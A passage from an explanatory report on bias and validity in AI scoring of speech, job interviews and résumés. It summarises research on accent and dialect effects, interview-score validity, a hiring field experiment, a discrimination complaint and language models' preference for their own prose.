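Such a test should also present each pair in both orders. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and triage in which ties and a preference for one position had effects as large as those of demographic group.

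Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. In side-by-side scoring, this reduced the gap between the versions on four traits and increased it on eight. Telling the model which text was in dialect often increased the bias, as Bui and colleagues also found in German. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, got flattering results for Black people with prompts that named a race rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

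### How an accent can reach the score

Suppose an applicant says "I been working there two years" in a recorded interview, where a speaker of standard English would say "I've been". A speech recogniser might transcribe the applicant's words exactly, so the scoring model would receive African American English (AAE). It might instead write "I've been", which hides the dialect from the scoring model. Or it might transcribe the phrase as nonsense, which could make the applicant seem confused.

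Accent can also make a score unfair when the transcript is correct. Some systems measure pitch, pace and pauses, which vary with a speaker's first language, and audio language models process the recording itself, including the accent. An inaccurate transcript might protect some speakers if it tidies up their grammar.

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

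If the word error rate is 28.5%, the transcript of a 200-word answer contains 57 errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) gives recent figures for African American English, *HiPPO* (2025) for Mandarin speakers' English, and *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) for six accents.

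| Speech | Recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAE conversation | Whisper tiny.en | 28.5% |
| AAE conversation | wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% |
| AAE conversation | Kaldi, larger version | 55.3% |
| English spoken by Mandarin speakers | Whisper large-v3 | 17.5% |
| Six accents, cloned voices | Whisper small | 10.8–11.5% |
| Six accents, cloned voices | Qwen3-Omni | 5.8–8.4% |

The groups can't be ranked from this table, because both the recordings and the recognisers differ. The AAE study used small or older systems and had no comparison group of other Americans in similar conversations. The Kaldi systems had error rates of 16% to 23% on their own benchmark, but some of the difference between those rates and their AAE results may be because conversation is harder to transcribe. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, reports that studies consistently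 find higher error rates for AAE speakers. Rates also vary among AAE speakers, and were higher for younger speakers than for older ones in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025).

Qwen3-Omni made fewer errors on Eastern European voices (5.8%) than on southern British ones (8.4%), but the low error rates across the six accents may not apply to people with strong accents. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues generated the speech with a voice-cloning program, using only two voices per accent, and the cloning may have weakened the accents. When they asked three audio models to name the accent, the models were right only 19% of the time, barely better than guessing, and nearly always answered "US English".

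None of these studies scored the transcripts, so they don't show how many marks a speaker would lose for a given number of transcription errors. Getting "the" wrong probably wouldn't change the score, but getting a technical term wrong could make a correct answer look wrong. Poor recognition can also harm people whose speech differs for other reasons, which is one of the issues in a deaf applicant's complaint about a video interview.

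### Loudness and lively delivery

Audio models can respond to features of a recording that are unrelated to what the speaker said. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that rate the quality of speech, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of the six could compare two clips directly. The researchers changed one property of a clip at a time and counted how often each model preferred the changed version, with a tie counting as half a win. A model that ignored the change would score 0.50.

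| Changed clip, compared with the original or neutral one | Average of the five judges | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Happy delivery | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Sad delivery | 0.40 | 0.22 |

All five judges favoured the louder of two clips that differed only in volume. Human listeners did too, by a slightly larger margin, so a human interviewer might not be fairer in this respect. An applicant's volume depends partly on the microphone and how far away it is. Employers can largely remove the problem by setting every recording to the same volume before scoring it.

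A bias towards lively delivery is harder to correct. People preferred a neutral voice to a happy one, while three of the five model judges significantly favoured the happy voice. If a model that scores interviews also favours happy voices, a reserved applicant could lose marks for speaking in a way that human listeners would prefer.

Lengthening the shorter clip with silence or repeated words made the judges favor it less. They preferred richer wording much more than people did, but in a real interview a fuller answer may deserve a higher score.

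The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the loudness or emotion that had changed their decision, so an employer reading them would be unlikely to notice the problem. Some effects also appeared in direct comparisons but not in separate scores, much as with dialect. However, these models judged the sound of speech, mostly in computer-generated clips, rather than a person's ability. The human comparison was also small, with 15 listeners and only 12 pairs of clips for loudness.

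### Answering accented speakers and scoring them

Most studies of accent and audio models test whether people with different accents get equally good answers. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions and found that accent made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered between 80% and 82% of the English questions correctly whether the synthetic voice was American, British or Indian. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

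Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked three models for advice in the cloned voices and had another model rate the replies. When that model rated each reply separately, accent had no significant effect. When it compared replies directly, those given to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192. Human raters also found them less helpful. These studies test whether a model serves its users equally well. A model that gives everyone equally good advice could still score speakers with some accents lower in an interview.

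There is much less evidence about scoring. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It had 12 audio models act as a senior human resources manager and assess each speaker's competence, manner, cultural fit and appropriate pay. In the main recordings, 406 people from six first-language groups, including Spanish, Arabic and Mandarin, read the same English paragraph.

Lin and colleagues scored the difference in assessments between groups from 0 to 100. With two groups, a score of 10 could mean that a model called 60% of one group "strong" and 50% of the other. For accent, the average score was 2.3 in the candidate reviews and 12.3 when the models suggested hobbies for the same speakers. Only one of the 12 models showed a statistically significant difference in its candidate reviews. In a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers who each read hundreds of sentences,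 seven models showed one, but the average score was only 2.0.

These small differences don't show that accented applicants would get fair scores. None of the speakers were native English speakers, so the test could not show whether models favour native speakers. Human listeners do seem to favour them. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) cites research in which people rated speakers with non-standard accents as less competent and less hireable.

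The speakers were also reading a set text, not answering an interview question. Four models scored exactly zero for accent on the main recordings, which could mean that they ignored accent or that they gave nearly everyone the same assessment. Real interview answers would give the models more reason to distinguish between candidates, and so more opportunity for accent to influence the result.

### Speaking tests and first languages

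An English speaking test has to compare people with different first languages, so a scorer that mishandles some accents would undermine the test's purpose. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) tests an experimental scorer that combines measurements of fluency using a fixed formula. Its scores correlated at 0.77 with human ratings of fluency across 130 samples of learners' speech.

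The agreement appeared to vary widely between first-language groups, from 0.40 for speakers from Taiwan to 0.94 for speakers from Thailand, but each group had only 4 to 20 people. The 95% confidence interval for Taiwan ran from −0.16 to 0.85, and four groups were too small to give a stable estimate. The researchers rightly concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the scorer was fair. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 in one group from 0.8 in another would take about 300 speakers in each.

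Even with enough speakers, correlations would not reveal the most obvious kind of unfairness, a uniform penalty against one group. If the scorer took one point off every Thai speaker, its correlation for that group would still be 0.94. Detecting such a penalty requires measuring the conditional score gap, as Gayed did for first languages in written essays.

Among people with the same overall human rating, the experimental scorer gave higher scores to those who spoke more fluently and, to a lesser extent, more accurately. Its scores were almost unrelated to how complex their language was or how easy they were to understand. A learner who pauses often but is easy to follow could therefore score lower than an equally able one who speaks more smoothly. If speakers of some first languages tend to pause more in English, that would also produce a score gap between language groups.

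## Scoring job interviews

A job interview uses what someone says as evidence of how well they would do a job, whereas a speaking test measures how well they speak. The main way to judge interview scores is therefore by their criterion validity, which is how well they predict performance at work.

### How an interview becomes a score

In a recorded interview, applicants answer set questions on video or audio, with no interviewer present. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, describes in detail how one commercial system scores the answers. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which sells the system.

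The system measures 15 competencies, such as adaptability, problem solving and composure. To test adaptability, it might ask applicants to describe a time when they had to adapt to a big change in a project, what they did and how it turned out. Answers average about a minute and three quarters.

HireVue first had 30 trained raters score recorded answers from real applicants on a five-point scale from "novice" to "expert". At least two people rated each answer. The raters worked on one competency at a time, which made the task easier. The answers for each competency came from a separate set of interviews, so that an applicant's good answer to one question wouldn't influence the score for another.

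A speech recogniser then turned the answers into text. One part of the program recorded which words appeared in each answer. Another part, a language model called RoBERTa that is closely related to BERT, turned the text into 768 numbers that reflect how the words are used in context. A regression found the weights on all these features that best reproduced the raters' scores. The system did not use faces or tone of voice.

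This makes it a fitted engine, like the one in Texas. An employer can instead give a general model the transcript, the job description and definitions of the competencies, and ask it for ratings. A typed interview works the same way but needs no speech recogniser, so it avoids transcription errors.

### Agreement, repeatability and group differences

HireVue's scores correlated with the raters' average scores at 0.66, and at 0.55 to 0.74 for individual competencies. The raters' averages had a reliability of 0.66, so even a perfect scorer would be expected to correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{0.66}$, or 0.81. By that standard, the system agrees well with people.

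Liff and colleagues tested whether scores were consistent for people who had taken two interviews, on average 44 days apart. Scores for the same competency correlated at 0.72 across the two interviews. This is a harder test than scoring one recording twice, because applicants could give different answers the second time.

The average scores of men and women, older and younger applicants, and four racial groups differed by at most 0.14 standard deviations in the data used to build the system. But the builders had penalised group differences when fitting the system, which made it somewhat less accurate, so small gaps in the same data are to be expected. They also had to use a program to guess applicants' race, sex and age from video thumbnails. It was right about race 87% of the time, and its mistakes would tend to make real gaps look smaller.

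Data from four organisations that used the system provide a better test. The largest gap was 0.20 standard deviations, but 12 of the 14 gaps did not differ significantly from zero. This is reassuring about group averages, but it can't show whether equally able applicants from different groups get equal scores.

### What a correlation of 0.24 is worth

The most important evidence comes from Liff and colleagues, who compared interview scores with measures of job performance for 1,124 people at five organisations. At a healthcare company, for example, 259 call-centre staff took the interview, and the researchers compared their scores with customers' satisfaction ratings. At a manufacturer, applicants for maintenance jobs answered one question about safety, and supervisors rated those hired on a three-point scale after three months. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24.

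If scores and performance both follow bell curves and correlate at $r$, the chance that someone with an above-median score is also an above-median performer is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

For a correlation of 0.24, this gives 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The table also shows how well the top-scoring tenth of applicants would perform on average.

| Correlation with performance | Above-median scorers who perform above the median | Average performance of the top-scoring tenth |
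|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 50% | same as all applicants |
| 0.24 (HireVue's system) | 58% | 0.42 standard deviations higher |
| 0.32 (interviews scored by people) | 60% | 0.56 standard deviations higher |

An employer that hires thousands of people could benefit considerably from an improvement of 0.42 standard deviations. But the score is weak evidence about any one applicant. Of every 100 applicants who score in the bottom half, about 42 would perform in the top half.

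The figure of 0.32 for people comes from a 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues, which combined 105 results from structured interviews, where every applicant gets the same questions. Nobody scored the interviews at the five organisations by hand, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.32 could partly reflect different jobs and different measures of performance. Even if people are slightly better, some employers will prefer the program because it costs less. Liff and colleagues calculate that having a person spend half an hour on each of 25,000 interviews a year would take 12,500 hours.

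### Whether the competencies are separate

In HireVue's system, scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average. The communication score correlated with the others at 0.74, higher than its correlation with the raters' scores for communication. An employer who receives separate scores for composure and problem solving, however, will probably assume that they measure different things.

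The design probably explains some of this. Raters scored communication from the same answers as the other competencies, and an applicant who explains things badly will also have trouble showing that they solve problems well. HireVue had also fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict the communication ratings before using it for all 15 competencies. Every score may therefore partly measure how articulate the applicant is.

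Scores from a general model can overlap in the same way. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored 117 people's typed answers to 12 questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and to one neutral question. Its scores for different competencies were substantially correlated with each other and even with the score for the neutral question.

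When the researchers statistically removed what the scores shared with the neutral question, collaboration and critical thinking became distinct, but communication and leadership still formed a single factor. Critical thinking was then mainly associated with verbal reasoning, and collaboration with conscientiousness. The researchers conclude that the interviews measure more than a general tendency to answer well, which is fair for the adjusted scores. An employer who uses the unadjusted scores is also measuring that general tendency.

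*The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance on the Validity* (Li, 2026), a study at Auburn University, scored people on traits they weren't asked about. A chatbot asked 133 people about their vocational interests, and fitted and general models used the transcripts to score their personality and intellect. The scores were about as valid as those from questions designed to measure those traits. Li suggests that employers could use one set of questions to measure several traits. The result also implies that a trait score may depend more on how people generally express themselves than on what they say about the trait.

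### General models as interview scorers

In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers recorded 685 people in mock interviews for a management traineeship. Two professional recruiters rated each person on four competencies and on the interview overall, and the models rated the transcripts.

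The models' ratings had an $R^2$ below zero when compared with the recruiters' ratings, which means that giving everyone the recruiters' average rating would have produced smaller errors. The models may have done better than this suggests, because their ratings were also too high, which lowers $R^2$ even when the ranking is right. If recruiters give three people 1, 2 and 3 and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ranking is perfect but $R^2$ is −5.

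In a simulated selection with fewer than ten places, under 10% of the models' choices matched the recruiters'. The overlap passed 50% only when there were more than about 200 places, and choosing that many candidates at random would give an overlap of 29%. The models' rankings therefore contained some information but were poor at identifying the best few candidates. Some of the mismatches would be due to chance variation in the recruiters' ratings, since the average of two recruiters' ratings had a reliability of only 0.56.

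GPT-4's overall ratings were nonetheless fairly repeatable. They correlated at 0.83 when it rated the same transcripts twice, and at 0.85 for 145 people who repeated the interview 7 to 24 months later. The ratings apparently reflected something stable about how people answer, but not the same thing the recruiters were rating.

One advantage of having GPT-4 read only the transcript was that its ratings of extraversion were less correlated with applicants' attractiveness. The correlation was 0.12 for GPT-4 and 0.25 for human observers, who rated attractive people as more extraverted.

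A later study, also done at Auburn, is more favourable to general models. Couvillion (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, fitted scoring models to data from 636 employees recruited online, then compared them with language models on 103 employees taking part-time business degrees in China. The language models' scores agreed more closely with other measures of the same competencies, distinguished better between competencies and improved predictions of outcomes more.

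The test may have put the fitted models at a disadvantage, because they were trained on one population and scored another. They also had much less training data than HireVue, which used more than 2,000 rated answers for most competencies. Couvillion's results suggest that an employer with little data of its own may do better with a general model, but they don't show that a general model would beat an established commercial engine.

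### How five ratings shrink to two

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tests nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers took ten answers to common interview questions from a popular collection of interview advice. They told each model that it was an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon hiring a software engineer, and asked it to give each answer one of five ratings. Repeated runs produced 4,600 ratings.

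| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| No Hire | 0% |
| Leaning No Hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning Hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong Hire | 0.4% |

The researchers summarise this distribution with its entropy, which measures how evenly the ratings are spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of ratings in category $i$. If the models had used all five categories equally, $H$ would be at its maximum of $\ln 5$, or 1.609. The actual value is 0.707, which is 44% of the maximum. The effective number of categories is $e^H$, or 2.03, so the ratings are about as varied as if they were split evenly between two categories. The models regularly used three categories, but one of them far more than the others.

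This resembles the compression of university marks, but the audit can't show how much of it is due to the models rather than the answers. All ten answers came from a collection of recommended answers, so they may have been of similar quality. An accurate interviewer might also have given most of them the same rating, but nobody scored them by hand. Including some terrible and some outstanding answers would have shown whether the models use the ends of the scale when they should.

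The intraclass correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Three of the nine models reached 0.75, the minimum the researchers recommend. Low values don't always mean erratic ratings, because the statistic also falls when a model gives different answers similar ratings. GPT-5.4 mini reached only 0.34, although it gave an answer the same rating every time in 60% to 80% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more clearly inconsistent, repeating the same rating every time in only 10% to 50% of cases.

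Changing the model could also change which candidate looks best. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro ranked the ten answers quite differently, with a correlation of 0.31. GPT-5.4 Pro always gave "Leaning No Hire" to the answer about a conflict with a teammate, while GPT-5.4 mini always gave it "Leaning Hire". Other pairs of models from the same company agreed closely, including two Gemini models with a correlation of 0.94, so not every upgrade will change the ranking much. An employer would have to rescore some old interviews to find out whether a particular upgrade does.

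The researchers also report that the same candidate's ratings could differ by two grades depending on the type of question. But the candidate gave a different answer to each question, so the higher-rated answer may simply have been better.

### The Monash field experiment

In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues, economists at Monash University in Australia and elsewhere, advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. They received 3,296 applications in 2024 and randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live Zoom interview or a control group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest.

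The researchers used a major commercial platform, which they don't name. The experiment probably tested a version of HireVue's product, because the platform's scorer has the same design, combining a list of words, RoBERTa and the same type of regression, and the researchers thank Liff for feedback.

The Monash experiment used fixed questions, and the AI only scored the answers. Avery and colleagues cite two experiments, one by Jabarian and Henkel and one by Aka and colleagues, in which an AI agent instead interviewed the applicants and people later evaluated them.

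#### Who completed the interview

In the control group, 85% of applicants confirmed their interest. Of those invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live one, although the live group had only 94 people. The completion rate for recorded interviews was also 40% among applicants whose résumés scored in the top quarter, so strong applicants dropped out about as often as others. Women were five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, a gap that did not appear in the control group.

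Researchers told some applicants that an AI would assess their recorded interview and told others that people would. Completion was three percentage points lower among those told about the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant, so most of the loss of applicants came from the recorded format itself. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and that employers invited more applicants to recorded interviews.

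#### Who would have been chosen

The AI and professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 recordings. The AI read transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened. The AI's scores correlated with the recruiters' at 0.43. About half of the applicants knew that an AI would judge them, which may have led them to present themselves as more analytical.

| Group | Share of all scored applicants | Share of AI's top quarter | Share of recruiters' top quarter |
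|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 48% | 63% |
| Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented minorities | 32% | 37% | 30% |

Comparing the top tenths is unfair because so many applicants tied on the recruiters' scores that the recruiters' "top tenth" contained the same people as their top quarter. The gap looks even wider in that comparison, with men making up 42% of the AI's list. The researchers built these hypothetical shortlists from the scores and did not report whom the organisation hired.

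A more diverse shortlist isn't necessarily more accurate, so Avery and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found profiles for around 80% of them. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of each outcome rose for each standard deviation increase in score.

| Outcome a year later | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
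| Found work (if previously unemployed) | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI predicts success substantially better than recruiters do. When they put both scores in the same statistical model, the AI's lead was significant only at the 10% level for the first two outcomes. The lead was clearer for seniority, but they hadn't listed that outcome in their advance plan, and much of a person's seniority comes from their career before the interview.

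The predictions were also weak in absolute terms. The AI score explained 2% of the variation in who got a new job (a correlation of 0.14), and the recruiter's score explained 0.6% (a correlation of about 0.08). Averaging several recruiters' scores for each interview would help only a little. Four recruiters' scores correlated with each other at 0.66, so by the usual formula, averaging them would raise the correlation with getting a new job from about 0.08 to about 0.09.

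Getting a new job is different from doing it well. Someone who interviews well will tend to get job offers, and many employers may use similar software to score interviews. If so, the AI score could predict who gets hired partly because it predicts other AI scores. The 0.24 from the five organisations is somewhat imprecise, but it concerns performance at work.

The researchers' best-supported explanation for the recruiters' poorer results is that recruiters formed an early impression and kept to it. Their scores for the first answer correlated with those for later answers at more than 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI, which scores each answer separately. An employer could reduce this problem without AI by having different people score different answers.

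Although the recruiters favoured certain round values, their scores were more spread out than the AI's. This doesn't fit another explanation, that the recruiters compressed their ratings more than the AI did. In the published figures, women's AI scores were 0.19 points higher than men's, or 0.25 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 0.76 points. The same calculation for the recruiters gives about one point.

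### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A scoring system can work well on average and still fail people whose speech it can't transcribe. On 19 March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a discrimination complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit, according to *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

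The complaint concerns D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. The ACLU (2025) states that she had worked for Intuit for several years and had received annual bonuses and positive feedback about her communication before she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit had her take a HireVue video interview and turned her down. The ACLU argues that the system was unlikely to recognise and analyse her speech accurately.

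The complaint is also about access to the interview. Proskauer's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* recounts that parts of the audio allegedly had no subtitles, and that D.K. asked for human-made captions but didn't get them. She then allegedly received automated feedback advising her to practise active listening.

Intuit and HireVue have denied the allegations, and no ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026. To show that automated scoring harmed D.K., an investigator would need to know how the speech recogniser transcribed her answers and whether a score based on them influenced Intuit's decision. The claim about captions doesn't depend on either fact, because an applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether a person or software scores the answers.

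The favourable research on group differences doesn't settle how the system treats Indigenous or deaf applicants. Liff and colleagues compared applicants by sex, age and four racial categories, none of them Indigenous, and did not study disability. In the Monash experiment, fewer than 1.5% of the scored applicants were Native American or Pacific Islander. To find out how the system treats deaf speakers, researchers would have to recruit enough of them and compare their scores from automatic transcripts with their scores from accurate ones.

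## Résumé screening: models that favour their own prose, and recruiters who follow them

Employers usually read résumés to decide whom to interview, so a mistake at this stage can end an application before the interview. Many applicants now write their résumés with language models, and many employers use language models to read them. Some models show self-preference, meaning they rate their own text above equally good text by people or other models. An applicant's chances of an interview could then depend partly on which model they used.

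### Measuring self-preference

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) draws on 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before language models came into wide use. Each contained a short summary of the applicant's strengths. The researchers removed the summary, gave the rest of the résumé to a model and had it write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then compared the two summaries, presented in random order, and picked the stronger. For this comparison, it was given neither the rest of the résumé nor a job description.

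The simplest measure of bias is how often the model picks its own summary minus how often it picks the human one. For eight of the nine models, this difference was between 26 and 98 percentage points. But the models may simply have written better summaries. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that allows for measurable differences in quality:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta+\text{differences in measured quality}$$

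Here $p$ is the chance that the model picks its own summary. The quality measures include length, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. When two summaries are equal on all of these, $p$ depends only on $\beta$, and the bias is $p-(1-p)$. For GPT-4o, $\beta$ is 2.305, so it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human-written one 9% of the time, a bias of 82 percentage points.

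In a second version of the experiment, the models only polished the human summary, with instructions to keep every claim the same. The table gives the bias in percentage points after allowing for measured quality. The last column is calculated from the published values of $\beta$.

| Evaluator | Model wrote a new summary | Model polished the human summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
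| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The polishing experiment is the fairer test because a model writing a new summary could add facts from elsewhere in the résumé. One applicant's own summary mentioned a friendly attitude and some customer service skills, while GPT-4o's version added a degree, two languages and four kinds of job. An evaluator that saw only the summaries had good reason to prefer GPT-4o's. Polishing largely removes the advantage of added facts, but the larger models still strongly favoured their own versions.

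Eighteen people also judged 30 pairs of summaries each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 tended to choose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the human-written ones. Each comparison had only three judges, so this is a rough check.

A model that chooses its own summary over a human's could also be favouring machine-written prose in general. When the models compared their own summaries with another model's, and the researchers controlled for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over LLaMA 3.3's. LLaMA 3.3 showed no significant preference, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 18 points. Most of the bias against human writing therefore seems to come from a general preference for machine prose, so an applicant could probably get much of the benefit from any good chatbot.

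### The simulated shortlist

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In every run, they entered five applicants twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the evaluator's. The evaluator chose four finalists from these ten entries. An unbiased evaluator would choose two entries with human-written summaries on average.

Applicants who used the evaluator's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. If the 60% is a ratio, model-written summaries filled about 2.5 of the four shortlist places. But the paper elsewhere uses "more likely" for a difference between two probabilities, and if it does so here, they filled more than three.

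The advantage in real hiring is probably smaller, because an employer's model would usually see the applicant's work history too. It also depends on what other applicants do, since nobody would gain an advantage if everyone used the same model.

### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues first told the evaluators to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. This cut the bias from 82 points to 61 for GPT-4o, from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 79 to 30 for LLaMA 3.3. They then had each evaluator vote alongside the two smallest LLaMA models, which cut the bias to between 23 and 30 points.

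The vote may reduce bias largely by adding noise. The smallest LLaMA's choices were almost unrelated to who wrote a summary or to its measured quality. If both extra models chose at random, the main evaluator would decide the result only when they disagreed, which is half the time. That alone would cut an 82-point bias to 41 without making the choices any better. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the panel still picked the better summary, which an employer would need to know before using such a panel.

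### Self-preference in newer models

The closest repeat with newer models, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), is about cover letters. Eleven models wrote letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates for each job. Nine of the models then scored the letters from 1 to 10, with and without the candidate's CV.

When letters were scored together with the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. The figure was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and practically zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. These differences are small compared with the gap of about 2.25 points between strong and weaker candidates when only their CVs were scored. The other evaluators also scored the first three models' letters above average. Across all nine evaluators, DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters averaged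 0.10 points above the mean, and GPT-5-mini's and Gemini 3.5 Flash's averaged 0.12 above. Subtracting these amounts leaves at most about 0.12 points that can be a preference for the model's own writing.

Measurable features of style, above all how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, explained nearly all the differences between writers, so there is little sign that the evaluators recognised their own work.

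Even small preferences can change a shortlist when candidates are close. Pagan and colleagues ranked each job's 50 candidates by CV and checked how many dropped out of the top 25 once the evaluator had also read their letters. When everyone used the same writing model, about two dropped out. About 1.8 more of the stronger candidates dropped out in the worst case, when they used a small model that runs on a laptop and the weaker candidates used DeepSeek V3.2.

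The experiment included no letters written by people, so it can't show whether newer models still prefer machine prose to human prose, which was the largest effect in the earlier study.

Models also respond to changes in presentation that have nothing to do with who wrote the text. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, compared pairs of invented candidates before and after changing only how their résumés presented the facts. With six small open-weight models, 29% to 46% of the comparisons came out differently, though some of these were changes to or from a tie rather than reversals. For one model, the paper breaks the results down by type of change, and a garbled layout altered more comparisons (47%) than AI polishing did (40%).

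### Whether models can pick the better candidate

An unbiased screener is of little use if it can't tell strong candidates from weak ones. This ability is hard to test on real applicants, because nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided the problem by constructing pairs of résumés so that the right answer was known in advance.

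They collected 186 job advertisements and had a model list the required and preferred qualifications in each. For each job, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a résumé that met the requirements exactly. The model then made a worse version by removing one to three required qualifications, and a better one by adding one to three preferred qualifications. A screener that read the résumés properly would always choose the better-qualified candidate. The models could also abstain, which was the right answer only when both candidates were equally qualified.

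The table shows how often some of the models chose the better candidate. In each range, the lower figure is for résumés written by Claude and the higher one for those written by Gemini.

| Screening model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
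| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Castleman and colleagues warn that errors in comparing similar candidates could deny thousands of qualified people a chance. Most of these errors were abstentions (93% for the median model). Claude Sonnet 4 chose the worse candidate in about 0.3% of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 18%. If an employer sends the undecided cases to a person, a model that abstains too often creates extra work but doesn't reject anyone by abstaining.

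The models did worse on real résumés from a Reddit forum, which the researchers altered in the same way. The share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5's share fell from 94% to 87% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 72% to 43%.

This measure, which Castleman and colleagues call criterion validity, tests only whether a model identifies the candidate who meets more of the advertised requirements. It doesn't show whether the chosen candidates would perform better at work.

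### Equal candidates from different groups

Castleman and colleagues created the equal pairs by rewording a résumé without changing the qualifications and giving the two versions different signals of race and sex. In software engineering, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly abstained on 99% of these pairs, GPT-5 on 98%, GPT-4o mini on 72% and Llama 3.1 8B on 18%. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96%, but it also abstained on many pairs where one candidate was clearly better.

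When a résumé stated the candidate's group, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases and other candidates in 24% on average. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Some of the gap may come from how the résumés indicated the candidate's group. One indicator was an award from a national association of professionals that named the demographic group, and an award for White professionals could put off an evaluator for reasons other than the candidate's race.

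Other research on names and résumés has produced conflicting results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews studies in which models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, women over men, or everyone else over Black men. The differences may come from the models or from the tasks, since some studies asked for scores and others for hiring emails. A model's age also seems to matter. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 pairs of applications each. It reports that the direction of racial bias reversed across generations and that only one model favoured names associated with White people.

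### Whether people correct a biased screen

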